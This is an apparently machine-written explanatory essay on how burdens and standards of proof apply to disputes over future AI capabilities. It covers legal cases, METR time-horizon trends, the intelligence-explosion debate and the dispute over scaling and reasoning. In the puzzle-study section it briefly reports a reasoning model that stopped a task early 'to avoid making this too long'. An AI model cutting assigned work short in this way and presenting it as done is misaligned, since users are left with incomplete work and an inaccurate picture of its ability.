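# Burden of proof in disputes over future AI capabilities

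## What a burden of proof is and what it decides

A burden of proof is a rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is not enough to settle a question. Courts need such rules to work, and scientists, regulators and ordinary debaters use looser versions. These rules matter a good deal in arguments about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, because much of the evidence that would settle those arguments does not exist yet.

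Two colleagues at a software company disagree about whether scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods, will produce systems that can run large engineering projects alone. The doubter asks the believer to prove that it will, and the believer asks the doubter to prove that it won't. The believer can point to years of rising test scores, and the doubter to a list of jobs that current models still botch. If a fair-minded listener finds the two cases equally good, going over the same evidence again won't settle which speaker has to give way. The three of them need a rule to decide that, and they have to get it from somewhere other than the evidence.

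### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers have thought longest about such rules, and the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that the burden of proof can decide who wins. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, believed he needed smaller classes and more intensive help than the public school district's plan offered, so they put him in a private school and asked the district to pay. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of proof, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

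The burden of persuasion moved in that case. The side that bears it loses if, after all the evidence, the decider is still not convinced to the required standard. The phrase "burden of proof" also covers the burden of production, which is the duty to bring forward some evidence before the other side has to answer. In a civil court, the judge does not look for facts independently. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis of these rules, points out that a plaintiff who bears the burden therefore loses if nobody introduces any evidence. The burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial as each side answers the other, but the burden of persuasion normally stays with the side that had it at the start.

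A presumption is something that people take as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. The Court thought the Schaffers were in effect asking it to presume that every school plan is invalid until the district shows otherwise, and it refused. A default is what people believe or do while the burden of proof has not been met. A legislature can set the default without saying who bears the burden, as Congress did for these hearings. Its "stay-put" provision keeps the child in his or her current placement until the dispute is over, but Congress never said which side has to prove its case.

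In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Court gave the burden to the party seeking relief, whether that is the family or the school district. This is the ordinary rule in American civil law, but other rules are possible. For years the US Department of Labor applied what it called the "true doubt" rule to benefit claims by coal miners and dock workers, under which the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. Justice O'Connor described the rule in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), where the Court struck it down because it conflicted with a statute on agency hearings. The Court did not hold that a tie must inherently go against the person who asks for something. Stevens (2005), in *Schaffer*, treated it as common ground among the justices that no single principle assigns the burden in every case.

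### How convinced is convinced enough

A standard of proof is how convinced the decider must be. American courts use three main ones, which the U.S. Supreme Court compared in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). If a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill, the builder needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. If the builder accuses the customer of fraud, some courts require clear and convincing evidence, because a wrong finding would harm the customer's reputation as well as take their money. If the state prosecutes the customer for theft, it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court explained that the standards differ in how they divide the risk of error. The two sides in a money dispute share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on almost all of it.

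The standard of proof often matters more than the burden. Under a preponderance standard, the burden of persuasion decides only the cases that end in a tie, and O'Connor remarked in *Schaffer* that very few do. Under the criminal standard, the prosecution loses the ties and also the wide range of cases in which the defendant is probably guilty but reasonable doubt remains. In an argument about AI, "the burden is on you" therefore means little unless the speaker also says how much proof they want. A doubter's "prove it" might mean "show that it's more likely than not" or "leave me no reasonable doubt", and those demands require very different evidence.

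*Addington* is also relevant to AI because the disputed point was a forecast. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he would probably be dangerous, and he wanted the state to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court chose the middle standard. It doubted that a state could ever prove to the criminal standard that someone is both ill and likely to be dangerous, and it observed that the criminal standard works because it deals with "specific, knowable facts". A claim about what AI will do in 2028 isn't that kind of fact either, so demanding proof of it beyond a reasonable doubt in practice decides the dispute against whoever bears the burden. The parallel is limited because the Court was also reassured that doctors and relatives would keep reviewing a commitment, so a mistake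 could be corrected, while some decisions about AI would be much harder to reverse.

### Four kinds of capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do something, now or by a given date. People who argue about AI tend to confuse four kinds of capability claim, each of which requires different evidence to prove.

One kind of claim is that a method will produce an ability. A single success proves it. If the claim includes a deadline, it is false if the deadline passes without a success. Until then, each failure shows only that the method has not produced the ability yet.

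The claim that a method will never produce an ability is much stronger than doubt about a dated forecast. A single success would refute it, but repeated failures cannot prove it, so its defender needs to show that the method has some limit that more computing power cannot remove. Debaters often switch between the two claims. Someone who doubts that scaling will produce an ability by 2028 does not have to prove that it is impossible, and refuting an argument for impossibility does not show that the ability will arrive by 2028.

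People can already test the claim that a particular model lacks an ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is good evidence about those models with the tools and instructions they had. It is weaker evidence that they would fail under any instructions, since a better prompt or more time can bring out an ability that a first test missed, and it is weaker still as evidence about next year's models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has asked models to design new tests for its researchers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.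 It also reports that METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

Finally, a developer may claim that a model is safe to release. That depends on what the model can do, who will have access to it, what safeguards surround it and how much risk the decider will accept. Good safeguards may make a model with a dangerous ability safe to release, and a model without that ability may become dangerous once users connect it to other software. Test results alone cannot establish that a model is safe to release, because that is partly a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

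### The year-long project claim

An invented forecast, the year-long project claim, helps show what the various rules do. The forecast is that by the end of 2028, AI built by scaling present methods will complete, without human help, a software project that takes a skilled team a year. "Without human help" rules out a group of AI agents working under a person who divides up the job and corrects their course. "Complete" means producing a result that a paying client would accept, not just a program that passes its automatic checks. The year is how long the whole team takes, so for a team of five the project represents about five years of one person's work.

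As of early December 2026, the published measurements do not settle the claim. The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one work week, doubling about every 3.6 months. A person's working year is about fifty such weeks, so at that pace the horizon would reach one person-year in about twenty months, in the summer of 2028, and five person-years in the spring of 2029. The deadline falls between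 those dates, so even someone who fully trusts the trend cannot consider the claim settled.

There are good reasons not to trust it completely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. A bigger worry is what the tasks measure. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it, and a client would judge it as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their own companies.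 At an 80% success rate, the projections for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half, and Naam finds that it is growing. The claim looks likely to miss its date if judged by the in-house figures.

Any such check soon goes out of date. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave it a 20% chance of passing 40 hours, which is about the length of the work week that Faisal reported in November. By early March the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts already felt much too conservative.

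### Belief, debate and action

Someone who asks who has the burden of proof for the year-long project claim may want to know what to believe, who must speak next, or what to do in the meantime. In court, the parties speak in a fixed sequence, and the judge makes a finding and issues an order based on it. One proceeding deals with all three questions, which is probably why a single phrase covers them, but nothing links them outside court.

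A person deciding what to believe about a claim on future AI capabilities does not have to pick a side. They can give the claim a one-in-three chance of being true, which leaves no tie for a burden of proof to break. Failing to prove or refute the claim does not settle whether it is true.

In a debate, the burden that matters is usually the burden of production. Once the believer has cited METR's trend, the doubter has to do more than repeat "you haven't proved it." Naam's comparison is an adequate reply, and the believer should then explain why performance inside the companies lags so far behind. Whoever runs out of replies loses the exchange, but the claim may be no less likely than before, since people can also run out of replies because they are tired or badly prepared.

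Action is different, because something will happen in 2027 whatever anyone believes. Suppose the head of a government tax office has to sign a five-year software maintenance contract that year. She thinks the year-long project claim is probably false and grants that the doubters have had the better of the argument, but she still insists on a right to cancel after 2028. The clause costs little, and paying for five years of work that a machine could do would cost a lot. In the same week she rejects a proposal to let her own engineers go, because rebuilding the team would take years if the forecast failed. She uses the same probability in both decisions, but a modest chance that the claim is true is enough to justify the clause, while she would want to be close to certain before dismissing the engineers. If she puts off both decisions, the engineers stay and the office keeps its current software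 arrangement. That default has disadvantages too, and it takes effect without anyone having to prove anything.

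## Whether the burden falls on whoever makes the claim

The most familiar rule for assigning a burden of proof is that whoever makes a claim must prove it. Roman jurists had a maxim saying so, and many people apply the rule without thinking about it. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) mentions experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Bailenson in which people tended to put the burden on whoever had started the argument.

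Two popular sayings build on this claimant rule. The journalist Christopher Hitchens wrote that a claim made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence. This principle, now called Hitchens's razor, concerns the burden of production, because it lets a listener ignore a speaker who offers no evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which raises the standard of proof for surprising claims.

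The best argument for the claimant rule is that a claim takes less work to make than to refute. Anyone can say in five seconds that AI will run most hospitals by 2028, while a careful reply might take a week. If hearers had to refute every unsupported claim, the people with the most time to invent claims would decide what everyone else worked on. A speaker with good reasons also has them ready, and one who expects to be asked for reasons will think more carefully before speaking.

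These are good reasons to ignore a claim, but not to think it false. An editor may rightly decline to print an unsupported tip about next month's AI model, but she has learned almost nothing about the model. The razor is also of little use in most serious disputes about AI, because both sides have some evidence.

### Who the claimant is

"Scaling will produce agency" and "scaling will never produce agency" are both assertions, where agency means that an AI pursues goals through many steps without supervision. Under the claimant rule, each speaker must prove their own assertion, and the rule doesn't settle what a listener should think if both fail. Only someone who says "I don't know, convince me" has asserted nothing, and few doubters stop there. A doubter who advises a ministry to plan for AI that stays much as it is now is also relying on a forecast.

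It is hard to place the burden on the positive claim rather than the denial, because people can usually reword one as the other. For example, denying the year-long project claim means saying that until 2029 AI built by scaling will need people's help to finish any software project of that size, which sounds like a positive claim about the lasting value of human engineers.

In a dialogue by George Berkeley that Dare and Kingsbury quote, Hylas says he will go on believing in matter until someone gives him good reasons to stop. Philonous answers that the proof should lie on "him who has the affirmative". Each thinks the other must supply the proof, Hylas because people already believe in matter and Philonous because he is denying that it exists. But a claim about every AI system that anyone will ever build by scaling covers more than a claim about one model this year, so it needs more support,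 whoever makes it and however they phrase it.

Sagan's maxim looks more promising because it depends on the content of the claim, but the word "extraordinary" causes difficulty. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning its probability before considering the evidence under discussion. On that definition the maxim is plainly right, since an improbable claim needs strong evidence to become probable. But people who disagree about AI usually disagree about the prior probability too. Someone who thinks first of decades of failed predictions about AI will find the claim about year-long projects extraordinary, while someone who thinks first of years of steady doublings will find a sudden halt extraordinary, so each can use the maxim to demand strong evidence from the other.

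### When silence is evidence

People misapply the claimant rule when they treat a failure to prove a claim as proof of the opposite. Logicians call this the argument from ignorance. Examples include "nobody has shown that scaling will stop working, so it will carry on" and "nobody has shown that scaling leads to agency, so it doesn't."

Some arguments of this form are good, however. If a railway timetable shows no stop at a village, a passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because the timetable would have listed the stop. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford explained the difference in Bayesian terms, by asking how much evidence should change the probability of a claim. On their account, a failed search counts more strongly against a claim the more likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true. The strength of the evidence also depends on the search's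 false-positive rate, and the conclusion depends on the claim's prior probability. Their experiments suggest that people reason roughly this way. Participants found "this drug is not toxic" more convincing after fifty tests without a toxic effect than after one.

Suppose a skilled team can bring out a certain ability in 95% of the models that have it, and never credits a model with an ability it lacks. If the team tests a new model and finds nothing, that result is 20 times as probable for a model without the ability as for a model with it. If a casual user who would bring out the ability only 20% of the time finds nothing, that result is only 1.25 times as probable for a model without the ability, so it is very weak evidence that the ability is absent. Yet the team and the user could both truthfully say "there is no evidence that the model can do this".

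With forecasts, it also matters when a success was due. As of December 2026 no AI had completed a year-long software project alone. This is very weak evidence against the year-long project claim, because even METR's trend would not bring AI that far before 2028, so believers in the trend and doubters both expected no success yet. A trend that flattened in 2027 would be much better evidence, because only the doubters expect that.

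### Proofs that nobody could give

Sometimes the claimant rule requires a proof that no one could produce. Lawyers call this *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. The traditional example is land ownership. To prove good title, an owner would have to show that the seller had owned the land, and the seller's seller, and so on back to the first owner. The doctrine of prescription changed the requirement, so that an owner only had to prove holding the land openly for a set number of years.

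A universal negative such as "no AI built by scaling will ever run a company" can create the same problem, because it covers systems that nobody has designed yet. Some negatives can be proved, though. Mathematicians have proved that there is no largest prime number, and anyone can establish that there is no elephant in the kitchen by looking. A negative is hard to prove when the search has no end and no known principle rules the thing out.

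The law also has remedies for cases where one side holds the evidence. For example, the owner of a patented manufacturing process may suspect a rival of using it but be unable to see inside the rival's factory. A court can presume that the rival used the process unless the rival shows otherwise, or order the rival to disclose how it makes the product. *Understanding Evidence* (2018), in *Allocation of Burdens*, quotes the more general American rule that a litigant does not ordinarily have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary".

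For arguments about AI, prescription is the most useful model. If a believer demands proof that scaling will never produce agency, the doubter can reasonably refuse and defend a narrower claim, such as a forecast for 2028 or a finding about one model with specific tools. The doubter must then stop claiming "never". The same applies to a regulator who demands proof that a model could never cause harm under any conditions. No developer could prove that, so the demand amounts to a ban.

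### When one side should have to prove more

Dare and Kingsbury argue that people too readily assume that one side of an argument must bear a heavier burden of proof than the other. In their view, an unequal burden is legitimate only if it serves the aim of the activity. It usually does not help people find out what is true, because it holds one view to a lower standard than its rivals. In that kind of inquiry, everyone who makes a claim owes reasons for it.

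They think courts and debating competitions are misleading guides to the burden of proof because finding the truth is not their main aim. Debating judges compare performances, so even a bad argument stands until the other team rebuts it. Courts protect rights as well as looking for facts. A New Zealand court, for example, threw out a marijuana charge against Chris Fowlie because the police search that found the drug was unreasonable. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) quotes the scholar Richard Gaskins on a related point, that courts deliberately exclude some information, such as third-hand reports of what a witness said, and burden rules compensate for the resulting ignorance. Scientists and forecasters have no similar reason to exclude evidence.

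Safety can also justify an unequal burden. Dare imagines offering his own ladder to a handyman who has come to clean the gutters. Dare has to show that the ladder is safe. The claimant rule also puts the burden on him, because he is the one who says the ladder is safe, but he and Kingsbury think that is the wrong reason. They put the burden on him because a fall would be much worse than a blocked gutter. On their reasoning, he would still bear it if he had said nothing and just left the ladder against the wall.

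Their example of a harmful burden of proof comes from medicine. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was linked to stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most specialists believed that excess acid caused ulcers and treated that belief as a default that only overwhelming evidence could change. Marshall and Warren ran a controlled trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

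Dare and Kingsbury accept that the doctors' position had some merit. The old drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within weeks and had fewer side effects than the first antibiotic treatments. A doctor could sensibly have wanted extra evidence before changing a prescription. But that was not a reason to reject Marshall's paper for a conference, as the Australian Gastroenterology Society did in 1983.

They also argue that, contrary to a common view, newcomers to a field must meet the same standard of proof as the defenders of an accepted theory. Newcomers often have more work ahead of them, but in a healthy science this is because the defenders have already done theirs and can point to the results. Doubters sometimes treat "AI will not change much" as an accepted theory, but to justify this they would have to point to the tests it has passed.

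Occasionally an unequal burden helps people find the truth. The buyer of a used car normally has to find out what is wrong with it, although the seller knows far more, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet and the buyer has a motive to look. In tax law, the burden of proving income falls on taxpayers, who are better informed because they keep the records. Where the burden should go therefore depends on who holds the information, who has a reason to disclose it, and how hard it would be to force disclosure.

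The test does not excuse a speaker from giving reasons. In *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster distinguish the evidence a person needs to hold a belief from the arguments that person owes others in a discussion. They think each burden should be unequal under different conditions. This distinction preserves part of the claimant rule. Someone who announces at a meeting that AI will replace the accounts department owes the meeting an argument, while a colleague who only listens does not. If the colleague privately believes that AI won't replace the department, that belief still needs evidence.

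The philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, added that such burdens move. On his account, as in a trial, the overall burden stays where the participants put it at the start, while a smaller one passes back and forth. A reasonable argument shifts the smaller burden to the other side, and a relevant question can shift it back. Some questions need evidence to do this. Asking whether an expert has ever worked on AI is enough to call for an answer, but suggesting that the expert is corrupt requires some evidence. Dare and Kingsbury accept that burdens move this way and would apply their test at each step.

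### Chalmers, Thorstad and the intelligence explosion

A long-running philosophical dispute shows how much these rules can settle. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion", which many writers call the singularity.

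Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. The first step is that people will create AI as intelligent as a human, probably within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. The third is that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow within further decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning wars, shortages of resources, or a decision not to build such machines.

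The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is about a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the improvements never stop but total only about 21%. Chalmers gave the thesis only brief support. His main example was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, namely "a computer and nothing of importance".

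Chalmers placed a burden on both sides. He wrote that opponents need to say where the argument fails and that proponents need to make the case that no obstacle will stop the process. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries, he admitted that he had no knockdown argument. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it.

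Thorstad took up that thesis. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he attacks the assumption that very fast growth would continue long after that. He begins with Sagan's maxim and then gives four more specific reasons for doubt:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold.
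- **One slow part can hold up the whole.** If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the process would become at most ten times as fast.
- **Growth runs into physical limits.** Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
- **More computing power has bought modest gains.** In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear improvement.

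He also thinks the Turing example proves very little, because it describes a single moment at the birth of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, and because intelligence is not the same as skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. To warn about projecting from a period of rapid growth, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

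Thorstad says these reasons "place a burden on advocates" to produce strong arguments. He derives the burden from the reasons, much as Walton describes, and not from the claimant rule. He is persuasive about Chalmers's original argument, because one anecdote about Turing cannot support a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

Thorstad's own conclusion varies in strength. In the working paper of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract, while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". Showing that a claim lacks support only requires finding gaps in the arguments for it. But the published paper also says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is a forecast and needs its own evidence.

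Critics dispute the starting point as well as the evidence. One commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about the paper, pointed to research suggesting that economic growth has sped up over most of history. For someone who accepts that research, further acceleration is an ordinary claim, so Sagan's maxim no longer supports Thorstad's position. Chalmers says it would be "extremely surprising" if evolution had come close to the limits of possible intelligence. Deciding who bears the burden would not help here, because the two sides disagree about what is normal.

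The same commenter's stronger objection was that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their effective number grows in step with the efficiency of their software. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to supply it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r* − 1), so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. If *r* is 1.5, for example, each doubling needs about 59% more effort than the last but takes about 21% less time.

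In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and a co-author (2025) use a more elaborate model to argue that strong growth is plausible. They also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying and much easier to support. One 90% interval for *r*, which they took from earlier research and corrected after a reader spotted a misplaced decimal point, runs from 0.82 to 2.42. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, and at the top it takes a third less time. The range does not establish the hypothesis or justify Thorstad in calling it uncontroversially false.

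The reader also doubted that copies of an AI researcher would add as much to research as the model assumes, because a thousand copies of one brilliant engineer would share her blind spots, and science often advances through disagreement. The co-author replied that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. If the reader is right, the effective research workforce grows more slowly than the model assumes, and *r* would have to be well above 1 for progress to accelerate.

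Thorstad invited advocates to name a plausible measure of AI performance that shows consistent exponential growth, and he wrote that nobody had. METR's time horizon, which doubles every few months, has since become a fair candidate, although Naam's in-house figures count against it. Most models of an intelligence explosion also require the doubling time to shrink, not just stay constant.

How impressive a trend looks also depends partly on the scale. Chalmers noted that his argument can fail if the measure of intelligence is changed, for example to a logarithmic one. Thorstad's chess example has the reverse problem, because chess ratings are already logarithmic. A player's rating rises by about 400 points each time their odds against a given opponent become ten times as good, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. "Linear improvement" in chess is therefore weak evidence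 that intelligence grows slowly.

The most important evidence is about *r*, and about whether AI already speeds up the research that improves it. METR reported in November 2026 that it probably does at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. That finding addresses doubts about whether the feedback loop has begun, but the loop could still slow down with each turn. Those who predict an intelligence explosion still have to show that the gains will outpace the growing difficulty of the research for many more doublings, and those who say the prediction is false need evidence that they won't.

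## How the burden moved in the dispute over scaling, reasoning and agency

Chalmers and Thorstad were arguing about machines that nobody has built. In the dispute over whether scaling will bring reasoning and agency, by contrast, developers kept building the systems in question while the two sides argued. Both sides have had to respond to new results every year or so, and their demands on each other have changed.

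### From a curve to a hypothesis

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or computing power. When computing power *C* is spent in the best way, the loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. They saw no departure from this trend but noted that it must level off before the loss reaches zero.

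That result concerns prediction errors, not reasoning. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed a link between the two in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI announced its model GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples, although OpenAI had not designed it to. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once engineers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training tasks.

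Gwern argued that a model could not predict text as well as a person without also reasoning as well as one. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A model that learns how often each letter occurs gets down to about 5 bits, and one that learns spelling gets to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, while people manage roughly 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model must learn such things as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Mistakes about these things barely affect the average loss. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right.

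Gwern had not found this argument convincing in the abstract, since nobody could show that a real model would reach such a low loss, but GPT-3 changed that. In the essay, Gwern then challenges people who were still certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, would not arrive for decades, asking whether they had predicted GPT-3 in writing and "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?"

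These are fair questions, and they put a burden of production on the doubters. But Gwern also admitted that he did not know what GPT-3's successors would learn, and that he knew of no one who did. Believers in scaling had a curve that predicted loss but none that predicted reasoning, so they could not have named a specific task and number either.

### Meaning and measurement

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) tried to identify a limit that more computing power could not remove. They distinguished the form of language, its visible marks or audible sounds, from its meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. They argued that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because written text contains the expressions without the intentions behind them.

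Bender and Koller illustrated this with a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to predict how one islander, B, replies to the other, A, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates B. The octopus manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it still passes as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" to anything. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

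Bender and Koller's argument covers less than people on both sides often assume. It excludes systems that learn from anything beyond form, such as photographs paired with text or questions with labelled answers. They also accepted that computer code containing tests of its own output might teach a suitably equipped system something about what the code does. As developers began to train models on images and human ratings, the argument applied to fewer products.

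Bender and Koller's argument is also hard to refute with results. If translation systems trained only on text became accurate, they wrote, this might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A doubter could say the same about any task. But they did predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the burden back on believers in scaling to show that the quantity on their graphs was the one that mattered. Predicting words, he argued, "is not tantamount to the kind of deep comprehension true AI would require". He added that the scaling laws were observations that, like Moore's law, might stop holding. As evidence, he reported that GPT-3, when told about a thirsty person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, continued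 the story with "drink it. You are now dead." He also cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a program built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

Marcus was right that a lower loss does not by itself establish comprehension, but his forecast that deep learning might already be nearing its limits now looks wrong. The article named no test of comprehension that would have satisfied him, although he had proposed one in *The New Yorker* in 2014, in which a program would have to answer questions about any video it was shown.

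The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you*, by another doubter, gave the kind of written answer that Gwern had asked for. It predicted that people would make wonderful things with GPT-3's successors, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would be comparatively weak at abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". Readers can check that last prediction, though the post hedged by allowing that the models' output would increasingly *sound* like the product of reasoning.

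In a follow-up essay two years later, Gwern complained that critics had gone from doubting that scaling would work to calling its success boringly obvious. The complaint is about the mood among critics and is not evidence that any particular critic changed position.

### The puzzles that defeated the reasoning models

By 2025 developers were selling "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Doubters now asked whether the written working was really reasoning.

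Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, distrusted the usual mathematics tests because the answers might have been in the models' training data. People had done better on the 2025 edition of one American contest than on the 2024 edition, while the models did worse, which would make sense if their training data included the older problems. The team therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The other three puzzles involved swapping checkers along a line, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging blocks.

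The team compared models with and without the reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and let them write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked the moves. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size both scored zero, and as the reasoning models approached that point they began to write less working, although they were well below the token limit. The team concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

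Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most clear-cut objection is that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the study counted these cases as failures. Those scores are worthless, but the objection does not apply to the other three puzzles.

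Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi needs some 41,000 tokens, while a 13-disk one needs 82,000 and would not fit. But most models collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Small errors could matter too, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets 99.9% of its tokens right and never corrects itself would complete the nine-disk list without an error only about 0.6% of the time.

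When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly. He ran only a few trials, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model might have remembered the program. The Apple team had found that giving the models the solution method did not help them, which fits Lawsen's view that they already knew the method but failed to carry it out.

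The collapse is good evidence that these models, in 2025, could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures in writing. Shojaee and colleagues also spoke of "fundamental" limitations, which is a claim about the method and needs much more support. They would have had to rule out early stopping and accumulated errors, then explain why more training could not fix any remaining failures. Lawsen would need more than a few trials on one famous puzzle to show that the models' reasoning was intact.

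### What 76% of researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Doubters often cite this figure, as in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a 2025 post on a forum for effective altruists.

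The post's author pointed out in the comments that the question covers all current approaches, not just language models, so the respondents' doubt is broader than Marcus's. Reinforcement learning was a current approach, because reasoning models were already on sale in March 2025. If developers reach AGI by scaling up reinforcement learning, the 76% will have been wrong, while Marcus could still say that the original recipe was not enough.

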